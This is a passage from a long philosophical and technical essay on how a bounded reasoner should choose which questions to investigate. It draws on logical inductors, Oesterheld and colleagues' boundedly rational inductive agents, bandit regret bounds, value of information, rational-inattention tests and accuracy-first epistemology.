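A simpler plan would be to have a logical inductor estimate the reward of each option and let the agent take the one with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this can fail even in a trivial problem. Each day the agent outputs 5 or 10 and receives a reward of 0.5 or 1, respectively.

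Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to choose 5 forever. One trader starts with most of the wealth and makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. Its bets hold the estimated reward near 0.5 for 5 and near 0 for 10, so the agent chooses 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about 5 are accurate and its bets about 10 are void, so it can do the same the next day.

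One remedy is to make the agent take every option occasionally, regardless of the estimates. It then outputs 10 almost all the time. However, Garrabrant points out that an agent that makes many decisions could do great damage by occasionally taking a terrible option. Forced exploration can also lead the agent to settle on a worse option when the reward depends on what others expect of it. Suppose the reward is (output + 100 × the predicted probability of a 5) / 1000. An agent that everyone expects to output 5 gets 0.105 by doing so, and one that everyone expects to output 10 gets only 0.01 by doing so. But the prediction is the same whether or not the agent is exploring, so each trial of 10 gives a slightly higher reward than 5 would have. The agent therefore learns to output 10 and ends up with about 0.01.

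### Promises and records

In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent sees a finite menu of options in each round t. It chooses one option and states an estimate eₜ, between 0 and 1, of the reward that option will bring. It then receives the reward rₜ, also between 0 and 1. Only the chosen option has a defined reward, so nobody has to work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

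The test compares the agent with a set of *hypotheses*, which are rules that each recommend an option in every round and promise a reward pₜ for taking it. The set might contain every rule computable within some time limit. The agent must meet two conditions.

*No overestimation* means that the agent's estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the limit. For every margin ε > 0, from some round on,

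(1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the first T rounds.

*Coverage* concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where pₜ > eₜ. To justify its rejections, the agent must point to a set M of rounds in which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record up to round T is

Σ (rₜ − pₜ), summed over the rounds in M up to T

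The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

An agent that meets both conditions for every hypothesis in the set is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. The coverage condition resembles the ban on exploitation because an agent fails it if a hypothesis can outpromise the agent forever without the hypothesis's record getting worse and worse.

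But a trader can be tested with small bets that barely move the market's prices, while a hypothesis can be tested only if the agent follows it. The coverage condition therefore requires the agent to run such tests. Oesterheld gives an everyday comparison in an interview with Filan (2023). You can ignore someone's predictions and still find out whether they were right, but if you ignore their advice to exercise more, you will never learn whether it was good.

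### Betting on digits of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues use an example to show how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment xₜ or a gamble that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Assuming the agent can't predict these digits, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should gamble when the sure payment is below 0.5 and take the sure payment when it is above 0.5. If the sure payments alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, this policy earns 0.65 per round on average, while always gambling or always taking the sure payment earns 0.5.

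The requirement of no overestimation alone "does not constrain choice at all", in the paper's words. An agent could always gamble and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, or always take the sure payment and use the previous payment as its estimate. Its average overestimation would go to 0 either way.

If we add a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ, it keeps every promise, so its record is 0 on any set of tests and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ. Because the agent can't overestimate, it must earn at least the average sure payment, which it could still do by never gambling.

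We can next add a hypothesis that always recommends the gamble and promises 0.49. If the agent can't tell in advance which digits are 1s, tests of this hypothesis will earn 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49 in every round. Similar hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise the agent's estimates to 0.5 in the limit.

The agent's estimates must now be at least the larger of 0.5 and xₜ, and it must earn that much on average. It can do this only by following the sensible policy in almost every round.

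### Why the hypotheses make promises

An agent could instead follow whichever rule has earned the most in tests, but its choice of tests could mislead it. In a version of an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, half the menus offer 0.2 and 0.4, the other half offer 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent earns the number it picks. One rule takes the largest number. A worse rule takes the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent tests the better rule only on the low-number menus and the worse rule only on the high-number ones, the better rule averages 0.4 and the worse rule 0.6, so the agent follows the worse rule.

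If rules make promises, the better rule can promise 0.4 on poor menus and 0.9 on rich ones. It always keeps these promises, so no selection of tests can justify rejecting it.

Random testing would also remove the bias, as it does in a randomized trial. But the agent would then need randomness that its environment can't predict, and Oesterheld and colleagues didn't want their theory to depend on it.

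### An auction for advice

Agents that meet both conditions exist. The proof gives each hypothesis an account of virtual money and holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and states the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

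Hypotheses that promise too much soon run out of money. Some may only have been unlucky, so every hypothesis also gets an allowance in each round. For example, the ith hypothesis on the list could get 1/(t × i²) in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance is then unlimited, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the hypotheses together receive only about 1.64/t in round t, which shrinks towards 0.

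The agent can overestimate only by as much as the bidders lose, and they can't lose more than they have received. After a million rounds they have received at most about 24 in total, so the average overestimation per round is at most about 0.000024.

Coverage follows from the same accounts. Whenever a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, its account must hold too little to bid the full promise, and therefore less than 1. The account always holds at least the hypothesis's allowance so far plus its record. Since the allowance grows without limit, the record at these times must fall without limit.

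The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. The logical induction algorithm is much slower because it has to search for prices at which its traders balance, as Oesterheld explained to Filan. However, the agent must take more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

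### What the agent will earn

The main guarantee applies when an efficient program can find an option on each menu that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and can also compute Lₜ. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues use the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Its record can never be negative, so the agent's estimates must eventually reach Lₜ, and its rewards must be at least as high as its estimates on average. An agent that can always decline a bet and keep its money therefore can't lose money on average in the long run.

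The same holds for random rewards if an efficient program can compute their averages. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the average, so its record rises by the law of large numbers. A version of the result covers rewards that are fixed but unpredictable to the agent, such as those depending on distant digits of pi.

The theory also covers rewards that depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know its own choice and so prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the guaranteed 0.5 almost every time. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though the theory allows many other outcomes.

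The theory can't guarantee more than "almost every time." Oesterheld told Filan that such an agent has to keep following hypotheses that did terribly in the past, in case they were unlucky. If it used this method to price bets on coin flips, it would name the right price in nearly all rounds but would also name every other price infinitely often. A logical inductor's prices converge, so it is better for forming beliefs.

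### When the options are questions

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, an option can be anything that brings a reward, including examining a question, though they don't discuss how an agent should choose its questions. Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose to examine either A, a familiar question with a reward of 0.3, or B, a neglected one with a reward of 0.6. It always examines A and estimates that the reward will be 0.3.

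The agent's estimates are exactly right, so it doesn't overestimate. But it fails the coverage condition because of the hypothesis that always recommends B and promises 0.6. This hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in every round, and its record stays at 0 because the agent never examines B. The table shows what happens under other policies.

| Agent's policy | No overestimation | Covers "examine B, worth 0.6" |
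| --- | --- | --- |
| Always examine A, estimate 0.3 | yes | no, because it never tests B |
| Always examine A, estimate 0.6 | no, it is 0.3 too high | yes, because B no longer promises more |
| Test B occasionally, always estimate 0.3 | yes | no, because B keeps its promise in every test |
| Examine B in almost every round, estimate 0.6 | yes | yes |

The conditions close each other's loopholes. An agent can avoid testing B by raising its estimate of what it will earn, but then it has to earn that much, and it can't do that by examining A.

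A hypothesis with false promises can still force the agent to examine a question. Some hypothesis recommends B in every round and promises 1. The agent must reject this hypothesis infinitely often unless its own estimates are eventually always 1, which would require it to earn 1 on average. It can justify these rejections only by examining B again and again and earning less than 1. An agent that meets both conditions therefore never permanently abandons a question that remains available, unless it is already earning the maximum.

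Here "question" must mean a recurring kind of question, such as "the next load case for the bridge". The agent can miss a valuable question on one day and still pass the test, just as a logical inductor can lose a single bet.

An agent could also use the auction to choose its questions and a logical inductor to answer them. The results would then enter the deductive process. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

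### What the test leaves out

The test's verdict depends on the rewards. If a load case is worth 0.6 and another proof that n + 0 = n is worth nothing, an agent that studies n + 0 = n fails. If the reward is instead accuracy, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, it is about 0.95 for a load case and about 1 for n + 0 = n, so the same test requires the agent to study n + 0 = n. How to decide what a question is worth is a separate problem. The reward also has to arrive promptly, but years of good work on the twin prime conjecture might earn nothing until the end.

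The theory is also *myopic*, meaning that it scores each choice only by that round's reward, so it can rule out the better research plan. Suppose that in each round the agent can answer a quick question worth 0.3 or do groundwork worth 0.2, and that in the round after groundwork it can also choose to answer a deeper question worth 0.9. Alternating between groundwork and the deeper question earns an average of 0.55 per round, while always answering the quick question earns 0.3.

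However, a hypothesis could recommend the option with the highest reward each day and promise exactly that reward. To cover it, the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.3 on ordinary days and 0.9 on days after groundwork. If the agent does groundwork every other day, its estimates average at least 0.6 while it earns 0.55, so it overestimates and fails the test. An agent that answers the quick question nearly every day earns about 0.3 and can pass.

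One repair is to treat a whole project as a single option with one reward at the end. Another, which Oesterheld suggested to Filan, is to give the winner of each auction a discounted share of later rewards as they arrive. He hadn't analysed this in detail, but he noted that a hypothesis with a good 100-step plan would have to bid less, because a bad hypothesis might win an auction halfway through the plan and spoil it.

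Myopia also lets the agent steer which options it will have later. The menus in the theory may depend on the agent's earlier choices, and a hypothesis can recommend only what is on the menu. Suppose the inspection agent can seal a panel on the first day, after which it can't examine the worn components. If it does, no hypothesis can recommend examining them from then on. The agent has turned down a better offer only once, and coverage allows any finite number of rejections.

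Finally, the test sets no deadline. Suppose the agent uses the auction and gives the i-th hypothesis on its list an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t. Suppose also that all the hypotheses ahead of "examine B" recommend A and promise at most 0.3. "Examine B" wins its first auction only when its total allowance exceeds 0.3, which takes about 1,000 rounds if it is fifth on the list and about 6 trillion if it is tenth.

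Tests of a disappointing option also become rarer. Suppose the agent now earns 0.6 from B, and the second hypothesis on the list always recommends a worthless question C and promises 1. The hypothesis has to save up more than 0.6 before each win and then loses it all, so each win comes about 11 times as late as the one before. If C became valuable just after a test in round 1,000, this hypothesis would not get the agent to examine C again until about round 11,000.

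Larger allowances would shorten these waits, but Oesterheld told Filan that they would also make the agent spend more time on nonsense.

### Bandit problems and guarantees with a deadline

Statisticians and computer scientists study similar choices as *multi-armed bandit problems*, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward, so it must balance trying other arms against playing the one that has given the best rewards so far. They usually measure success by *regret*, the amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have beaten the agent. An agent that always examines A has a regret of 0.3 per round, so it fails by this standard too.

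Minimizing regret can conflict with maximizing reward when the rewards depend on predictions of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, the lowest possible expected reward.

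The payoff from examining something can depend on whether someone else predicted the choice. Suppose a fraudster foresees which of two accounts an auditor will examine and always hides the fraud in the other. An auditor that doesn't randomize will earn 0 whichever account it examines, and it can pass the test of Oesterheld and colleagues without ever catching the fraudster, as long as it keeps trying both accounts. The test would require it to do better only if its options included choosing the account by a coin toss the fraudster can't predict.

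More recent work on bandits limits losses after a given number of rounds, which the test does not. Vanessa Kosoy began this work with *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), where a hypothesis can be an incomplete description of the world. For each option, it gives a set of probability distributions, and the environment may use any of them in any round, even adversarially. For example, a hypothesis could specify that examining B gives a reward of 0.6 on average and leave the reward for A unspecified. If that hypothesis is true, the learner should get an average reward of nearly 0.6 per round.

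Kosoy proved that, for a class of problems with linear structure, the total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly like √T. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the total is 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the approach to a much wider range of decisions. Their method for estimating rewards imitates a prediction market. The analysis requires a bound on the total amount by which the estimates exceed the rewards, a finite-time counterpart of no overestimation. Their agent chooses options that either yield high rewards or help tell the hypotheses apart, so it explores more deliberately than an auction that hands out allowances. They didn't address how to compute the agent's choices efficiently.

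In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a polynomial-time learner achieves the √T rate, which no learner can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. They also proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

These guarantees require stronger assumptions. The true hypothesis, which may be incomplete, must be in the learner's class, and the efficient learner requires a particular linear form. The set of options must also stay the same in every round, so the guarantees don't cover an agent that seals the panel on the first day.

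## Can there be a standard for attention that does not say which questions matter?

The test that Oesterheld and colleagues proposed can force an agent to examine a neglected question, but only after somebody has said what an answer is worth. Decision theorists derive that value from the choices an answer would improve. Some epistemologists have tried to derive it from accuracy alone, and philosophers who study inquiry usually start from whatever the inquirer wants to find out. All of these approaches can rank questions, but none can rank two unrelated questions without a judgement of importance from outside the agent's credences and evidence.

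### What an answer is worth to a decision

Suppose the engineer with the bridge scan must decide whether to open the bridge. Opening it is worth 10 if it is sound and −20 if it is cracked, and keeping it closed is worth 0. With a 30% chance of a crack, opening has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so without a scan the engineer would open it.

The table applies these payoffs to the scan's two possible results, which have the same probabilities as before.

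| Result | Chance | Chance of a crack | Value of opening | Best action | Value of best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 38% | 63.2% | −8.9 | keep closed | 0 |
| No alarm | 62% | 9.7% | 7.1 | open | 7.1 |

An engineer who scans first can expect 0.62 × 7.1 = 4.4, which is 3.4 more than without the scan. This difference is the scan's *value of information*, meaning the expected gain from learning the result before deciding. A perfect inspection would raise the expected value to 7, so it is worth 6. Learning the colour of the paint is worth nothing, because the engineer would make the same decision whatever the colour.

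The value of information is never negative if the information is free. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Write V(a | e) for the expected utility of action a after result e. An agent that decides at once picks a single action for all results and gets

max over a of Σ P(e) × V(a | e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result and gets

Σ P(e) × (max over a of V(a | e))

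The action that looks best now is still available after every result, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. The two are equal only if the same action is best after every possible result.

This ranks the perfect inspection above the scan and the scan above the paint, but the ranking depends on the payoffs. A contractor who earns 10 for opening the bridge, whether it is sound or cracked, would open it after either result. The scan is therefore worth 3.4 to the engineer and nothing to the contractor, even if they have the same credences about the crack.

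### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof assumes that looking is free, that it changes neither the facts nor the payoffs, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, because the proof's assumptions can fail. For example, a quiz contestant who forfeits the prize by looking up the answer is better off not looking.

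Some of the assumptions can be weaker. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain, such as someone who glimpses a colour in bad light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 20% and 40%", under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. (Dorst's standard for a rational change of opinion also builds on the value of evidence.)

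The assumption that looking uses no resources causes the most trouble for a bounded reasoner, because thinking always takes time. If the assumption held, under the theorem the agent could look at everything and would not need to rank questions. When answers do take resources, the agent must weigh those resources against the gain, and estimating the gain also takes thought. For example, a mathematician can't work out what each possible proof would be worth without doing some of the mathematics.

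### Swapping attention between decisions

An outsider usually can't see how much effort an agent needs to reach an answer. An inspector who gets an important verdict wrong may have been careless, or a closer look may have taken more effort than it was worth. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test that doesn't require the outsider to know how much effort is needed.

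The outsider records how often the agent picks each option in each state of the world. These frequencies show how likely each state was when the agent picked a given option, which sets a minimum on how much the agent learned. The record must then meet two conditions:

- **No improving action switches.** Each choice was the best one available, given what the agent had learned.
- **No improving attention cycles.** Reassigning what the agent learned from one decision to another would not raise the total payoff.

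Suppose an inspector judges whether components are faulty, and half of them are. A correct verdict earns 100 on some components and 10 on others, and a wrong one earns nothing. The inspector is right 60% of the time where 100 is at stake and 90% of the time where 10 is at stake. For one decision of each kind, the expected earnings are

0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 69

If the inspector had used the careful method on the valuable component and the careless one on the other, they would have been

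0.9 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 96

The swap raises the total, so the inspector fails the second condition. High costs can't excuse this, because no single extra cost for the careful method would make both of the inspector's choices rational. The careful method would have earned 30 more than the careless one on the valuable component, so skipping it there was rational only if it cost at least 30 more. It earned only 3 more on the cheap component, so using it there was rational only if it cost at most 3 more.

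In a 2014 version of the paper, Caplin and Dean illustrate the condition with a less obvious mistake. An agent faces two decisions, and in each it must guess which of two equally likely states holds. In the first decision, a correct guess pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other. In the second, it pays 10 in both. The agent is right two-thirds of the time in the first decision, which is the more valuable one, and three-quarters of the time in the second. Its expected payoffs total 17.5, and swapping its attention between the two decisions would raise the total to about 17.9.

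Caplin and Dean proved that a record meets both conditions exactly when some cost of information would make the agent's behaviour optimal. The same two conditions apply if the agent learns step by step and decides as it goes when to stop.

They also ran experiments with students, who saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls. In the simplest, 46 students had to tell whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with no time limit, for prizes between $2 and $30. Students learned more when the prizes were larger. In another experiment, each of 45 students faced four decision problems in random order. One problem offered a safe option and an option that paid slightly more for one count of red balls and slightly less for the other. The other three problems added a third option, which paid considerably more than the safe one for one count and considerably less for the other, so the count was worth knowing.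 Adding the third option also changed how often students picked the other two. The theory allows for this, because a student who counts the balls to judge the third option may discover that one of the others is better.

### How to neglect a question and still pass

The inspector failed under the payoffs that the outsider assigned. But suppose the inspector is secretly devoted to the owner of the cheap components and values a correct verdict at 100 on those and 10 on the others. Under these payoffs, the inspector earned 0.6 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, and the swap would lower the total to 69, so the same behaviour passes.

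Caplin and Dean consider what happens if the outsider doesn't know the payoffs. A record then passes if there is any set of payoffs and starting credences that fits it, as long as the payoffs don't make the agent indifferent between everything. This version of the test still rules something out. Suppose there are two possible prizes, and the agent can choose from three options:

| Option | Prize in state 1 | Prize in state 2 |
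| --- | --- | --- |
| a | apple | pear |
| b | pear | apple |
| c | apple | apple |

When a, b and c are all on offer, the agent always picks a in state 1 and b in state 2. It must therefore prefer apples, and learning the state must have taken no effort, because c would have given it an apple without any. But when only a and b are on offer, the agent always picks a, and so it gets a pear in state 2. No preference between apples and pears explains both sets of choices. An agent fails this version of the test because it pursues a goal inconsistently, whatever the goal is.

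An agent can also pass by being equally careless about everything. An inspector who is right 60% of the time at both stakes passes, because a swap changes nothing. Caplin and Dean point out that models in which attention never responds to incentives satisfy both conditions.

The test is weaker still when the decisions depend on different facts, as when an agent chooses between topics. Suppose an agent earns 100 for a correct verdict on a bridge and 10 for a correct verdict on a crossword clue. Each verdict is a choice between two equally likely answers. The agent never looks at the bridge, so it is right about it half the time, and it is right about the crossword 90% of the time. On average it earns 50 + 9 = 59. If it swapped what it had learned between the two decisions, it would have only crossword facts for the bridge and none for the crossword. It would then be guessing on both and would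 earn 50 + 5 = 55. The swap doesn't help, so the agent passes. Facts about bridges might be impossible to get, and the record doesn't rule this out. An outsider who knows that they are easy to get can object, but the test doesn't use that knowledge.

*Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) found that the attention-cycles condition is a special case of the General Axiom of Revealed Preference. Economists use this axiom to test whether a shopper's purchases fit any stable set of preferences, so a shopper who consistently buys only sweets passes.

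### Accuracy without stakes

Payoffs differ between agents, so one might look for a value that every inquirer shares. According to *accuracy-first epistemology*, the value of a credence is its closeness to the truth. Philosophers usually measure this closeness with the Brier score.

The most natural way to apply this to attention is to have the agent examine the question whose answer would most improve its expected score. If an agent has credence p in a statement, settling it lowers the expected Brier score by p(1 − p). Settling a load case with a 5% chance of failure is worth 0.0475, while settling n + 0 = n is worth almost nothing to an agent already sure of it. This is better than judging agents by the scores themselves, which favoured the agent that studied n + 0 = n. However, settling a fair coin toss is worth 0.25, so under this rule the agent should watch coin tosses rather than check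 the bridge.

We also have to add up accuracy over some list of statements, and people don't have credences about everything. In *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), Carr asks how gaining or losing a credence should affect the value of a person's beliefs as a whole. In her example, someone has 80% credence in a true statement A and can form a 60% credence in another true statement B. For simplicity, the table leaves out their negations.

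| Way of scoring | A only | A and B | Effect of adding B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total of Brier penalties (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.20 | worse |
| Average of Brier penalties (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.10 | worse |
| Total of rewards, each 1 minus the penalty (higher is better) | 0.96 | 1.80 | better |
| Total gain over a 50% guess (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.30 | better |

If we add up the penalties, every uncertain credence increases the total, however good the credence is. The best policy is then to have credences only in statements one can be certain of, such as tautologies.

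Averaging the penalties gives the same result. Someone with these two credences expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on B, so dropping B lowers the expected average from 0.20 to 0.16. Dropping A as well, and keeping only certainties, lowers it to 0. A person who wants a good average, like a forecaster who wants a good track record, should therefore drop the hard questions.

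Adding up rewards has the opposite effect. Even a 50% credence earns 0.75, so an agent can always raise its total by forming another one. It could spend its life on 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and so on, earning 1 each time. It would even raise its total by becoming certain of both a statement and its negation, since one of the two must be true. Carr doesn't rule out this way of scoring. She is discussing ideal agents, who have unlimited room for trivia and could always replace the contradictory credences with coherent ones. But an agent with limited time has to leave something out, and adding up rewards gives it no reason to leave out trivia.

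The last row of the table is a version of Carr's "better than chance" proposal, which treats having no credence in a statement as equivalent to having an unopinionated one. A credence then adds value only if it is closer to the truth than the unopinionated credence would be. This removes the automatic reward for dropping or adding questions, but it isn't clear which credence is unopinionated. Suppose someone has a 40% credence that a wall is red, and it is. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the unopinionated credence is 50%, so theirs is worse than chance. If the possibilities are "red", "blue" and "green", the unopinionated credence is 33%, so theirs is better than chance. Carr concedes that the choice depends on the theorist's perspective.

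This proposal also leaves agents with a reason to choose trivia. With 50% as the neutral point, an agent's expected score for a credence of p is (p − 0.5)², which is highest for statements it is already sure about.

### A billion guesses about particles

Any score that adds up accuracy also implies that, for any set of excellent credences, a large enough set of credences barely closer to the truth than a guess would be better. Carr compares this to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" in ethics, which is that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

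Under the score in the last row of the table, a 99% credence in a truth gets 0.2499 and a 51% credence gets 0.0099. An agent with 99% credence in each of a million truths therefore has a lower total score than one with 51% credence in each of 26 million.

In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot compares near-certain credences in all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire with minimally accurate credences about whether there is a particle at this or that point in space and time. With enough points, the second set ranks higher. Talbot thinks this ranking is obviously wrong, and that a theory that implies it isn't measuring anything worth having.

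He considers and rejects several ways to avoid the conclusion. One could refuse to compare sets of credences about different statements, but then omniscience would be no better than knowing a single truth. One could count only very accurate credences as good, for example those above 90% in a truth. But each 89% credence in a truth would then be slightly bad, and enough of them would be worse than being certain of a falsehood. One could make each credence count for less as the set grows. But then adding good credences can make a set worse, because they dilute the value of the ones already there, and adding a few bad ones can be preferable.

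Talbot's solution is to distinguish interesting topics from boring ones. Accurate credences on boring topics, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, have either no value or so little that no number of them could match the value of one interesting truth. According to Talbot, Richard Pettigrew instead accepts the repugnant conclusion because every way of avoiding it is equally implausible. Talbot replies that Pettigrew didn't consider the distinction between topics. Ethicists can't draw a similar distinction between lives without saying that some people's lives hardly count, whereas most people already believe that some facts aren't worth knowing.

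That seems right about dust motes, but Talbot doesn't say what makes a topic interesting. He leaves open whether interest is purely epistemic or involves practical concerns, whether it varies between situations, and whether it has a sharp boundary. A standard of attention needs answers to these questions.

Weights that would tell an agent what to attend to also undermine one of the main arguments for a standard that applies to all its answers. Accuracy-first epistemologists defend the laws of probability by showing that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. Suppose someone has 70% credence that the number of dust motes is even and 70% that it is odd. Their total squared error is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 in either case, and 50% for each would reduce it to 0.50. If accuracy about dust motes has no value, this improvement has no value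 either, and the argument gives no reason to be coherent about them. Talbot concludes that an appeal to accuracy can't establish that all credences should be coherent.

Talbot goes further in his later book, *The End of Epistemology As We Know It*, arguing that the norms philosophers usually study don't matter enough. *Searching for Epistemic Norms that Matter*, a review of the book, reports that his proposed replacements sometimes permit incoherent or clearly false beliefs.

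### Counting the windows of the Chrysler Building

Norms of inquiry apply to what people do to find things out, and norms of belief apply to the conclusions they draw. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that the two conflict. ("Zetetic" comes from a Greek verb for seeking.) In her example, someone in the window business stands outside Grand Central Station and spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. During that hour they could learn a vast number of other things by watching the crowd or drawing new conclusions from what they already know. To get the count right, they have to ignore nearly all of these things.

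Friedman's norm of inquiry is that if one wants to figure out a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. A standard norm of belief is that one may always come to know something one is in a position to know. The person counting windows doesn't violate either norm, because the second norm permits learning about the crowd but doesn't require it. But if both norms belong to epistemology, then epistemology both permits and forbids learning about the crowd.

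One way to avoid a conflict between norms of belief and norms of inquiry is to deny that they are norms of the same kind. The rules of chess permit many moves that a good player shouldn't make, and this doesn't make chess incoherent. Thorstad (2021), in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, asks how the two sets of norms are related before asking whether they conflict, and he denies that traditional norms of belief are norms of inquiry. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic. *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn* also rejects merging the two. Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, instead unifies them by basing both kinds of reasons on the pursuit of aims.

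Separating the norms seems the better reply, since the window-counter's permission concerns whether the evidence is good enough for a belief, while the prohibition concerns how to spend the hour. An agent's credences can meet every norm of belief while it spends the hour badly, just as an agent can be calibrated and still have a poor query policy.

Whoever wins this debate, Friedman's norm applies once a person already wants to know something, so it doesn't determine which question to ask. It applies equally to counting windows and counting dust motes. Under the norm, a person who wants both counts ought to take the means to both, in no particular order. Friedman asks whether a boring or evil aim can create a requirement. She sets the problem aside by choosing examples in which the inquirers have excellent reasons for their aims, so the importance of the question is already built into the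 examples.

Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, describes Thorstad's more recent work as holding that the value relevant to inquiry is simply moral value. That would make the bridge more important than the dust motes, because people could die on the bridge. But the ranking would depend on a moral judgement that is not contained in the agent's credences or its evidence about the bridge.

### Burning the ecosystem

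Carr believes that inquiry has a value of its own, distinct from morality, but she argues that this value can't be accuracy. Suppose a biologist has found a small, isolated ecosystem of peculiar plants and fungi that will change in unpredictable ways. If the biologist observes it, much about its future will remain uncertain, but burning it to ash would make its future easy to predict. If the best act of inquiry were the one that leads to the most accurate credences, good inquiry would require burning the ecosystem.

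Another of her examples is an urn with an unknown mix of blue and white balls. One can watch some draws, or pour in blue dye and be certain that every ball is blue. Suppose the urn is equally likely to be 80% blue or 20% blue. After watching one draw, an observer has 80% credence in one of the two mixtures and an expected Brier score of 0.16. Someone who dyes the balls instead scores 0.

Carr argues that we can come to have true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and that inquiry should aim only at discovery. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

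Carr considers several objections. The most serious is that observing the ecosystem may reveal general laws. These laws are either more important than facts about one patch of fungus or imply so many other facts that learning them outweighs what the biologist would gain from the fire. Carr replies by changing the example. If there are many such ecosystems and the others will reveal the same laws, burning this one loses little general knowledge and still makes its future certain. Burning it might then be permissible, but the accuracy view implies that it is required, which Carr finds implausible.

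A defender could answer that the future of a pile of ash deserves no weight. Observing does better than burning on some lists of propositions, but Carr points out that burning does better on others, so the defender would have to justify excluding those. Appealing to laws that imply many facts doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide which facts to count. If every fact counted equally, a law that settles 100 facts about bridges would rank below a photograph that settles the positions of 10,000 dust motes.

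Carr argues that there is no clear class of acts of inquiry, in reply to the further objection that arson isn't one. Eating a taco provides evidence about whether the salsa has gone off, so it would count as an act of inquiry if gathering evidence were enough.

She explores an alternative, *zetetic observationalism*, without endorsing it. On this view, accuracy about a proposition contributes to the value of inquiry only if none of the agent's available actions would change that proposition's chance of being true. If the agent could dye the next ball, accuracy about its colour doesn't count, but accuracy about whether it would be blue if the agent left the urn alone does. Dyeing the balls teaches the agent nothing about that, so the incentive to dye them disappears. Experiments keep their value, because introducing a new species into the ecosystem shows how the ecosystem would respond, which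 the agent can't control.

Carr acknowledges that the view has drawbacks. An engineer who can repair the bridge can affect whether it will fail, so learning whether it will fail has no direct value for inquiry. The value comes from learning what would happen with and without the repair. The view also can't serve as a theory of rational belief. If accuracy about controllable facts didn't count toward rational belief either, incoherent credences about those facts would be no worse than coherent ones. Talbot found the same problem with boring topics.

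As a standard for attention, observationalism excludes some questions but does not rank the rest. Questions about dust motes on a distant planet easily meet its condition, since nobody can affect the motes.

### How far a ranking can go without weights

Some pairs of questions can be ranked without deciding which matters more. If the answer to one question always includes the answer to another, and both take the same resources to answer, the first is at least as valuable for every decision. For example, knowing which load cases would break the bridge is at least as useful as knowing only whether any would. The statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that one source of information is at least as valuable as another for every decision exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. Caplin and Dean use this result in their test. So if both are free, a perfect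 inspection is better than the scan for the engineer and at least as good for the contractor or anyone else.

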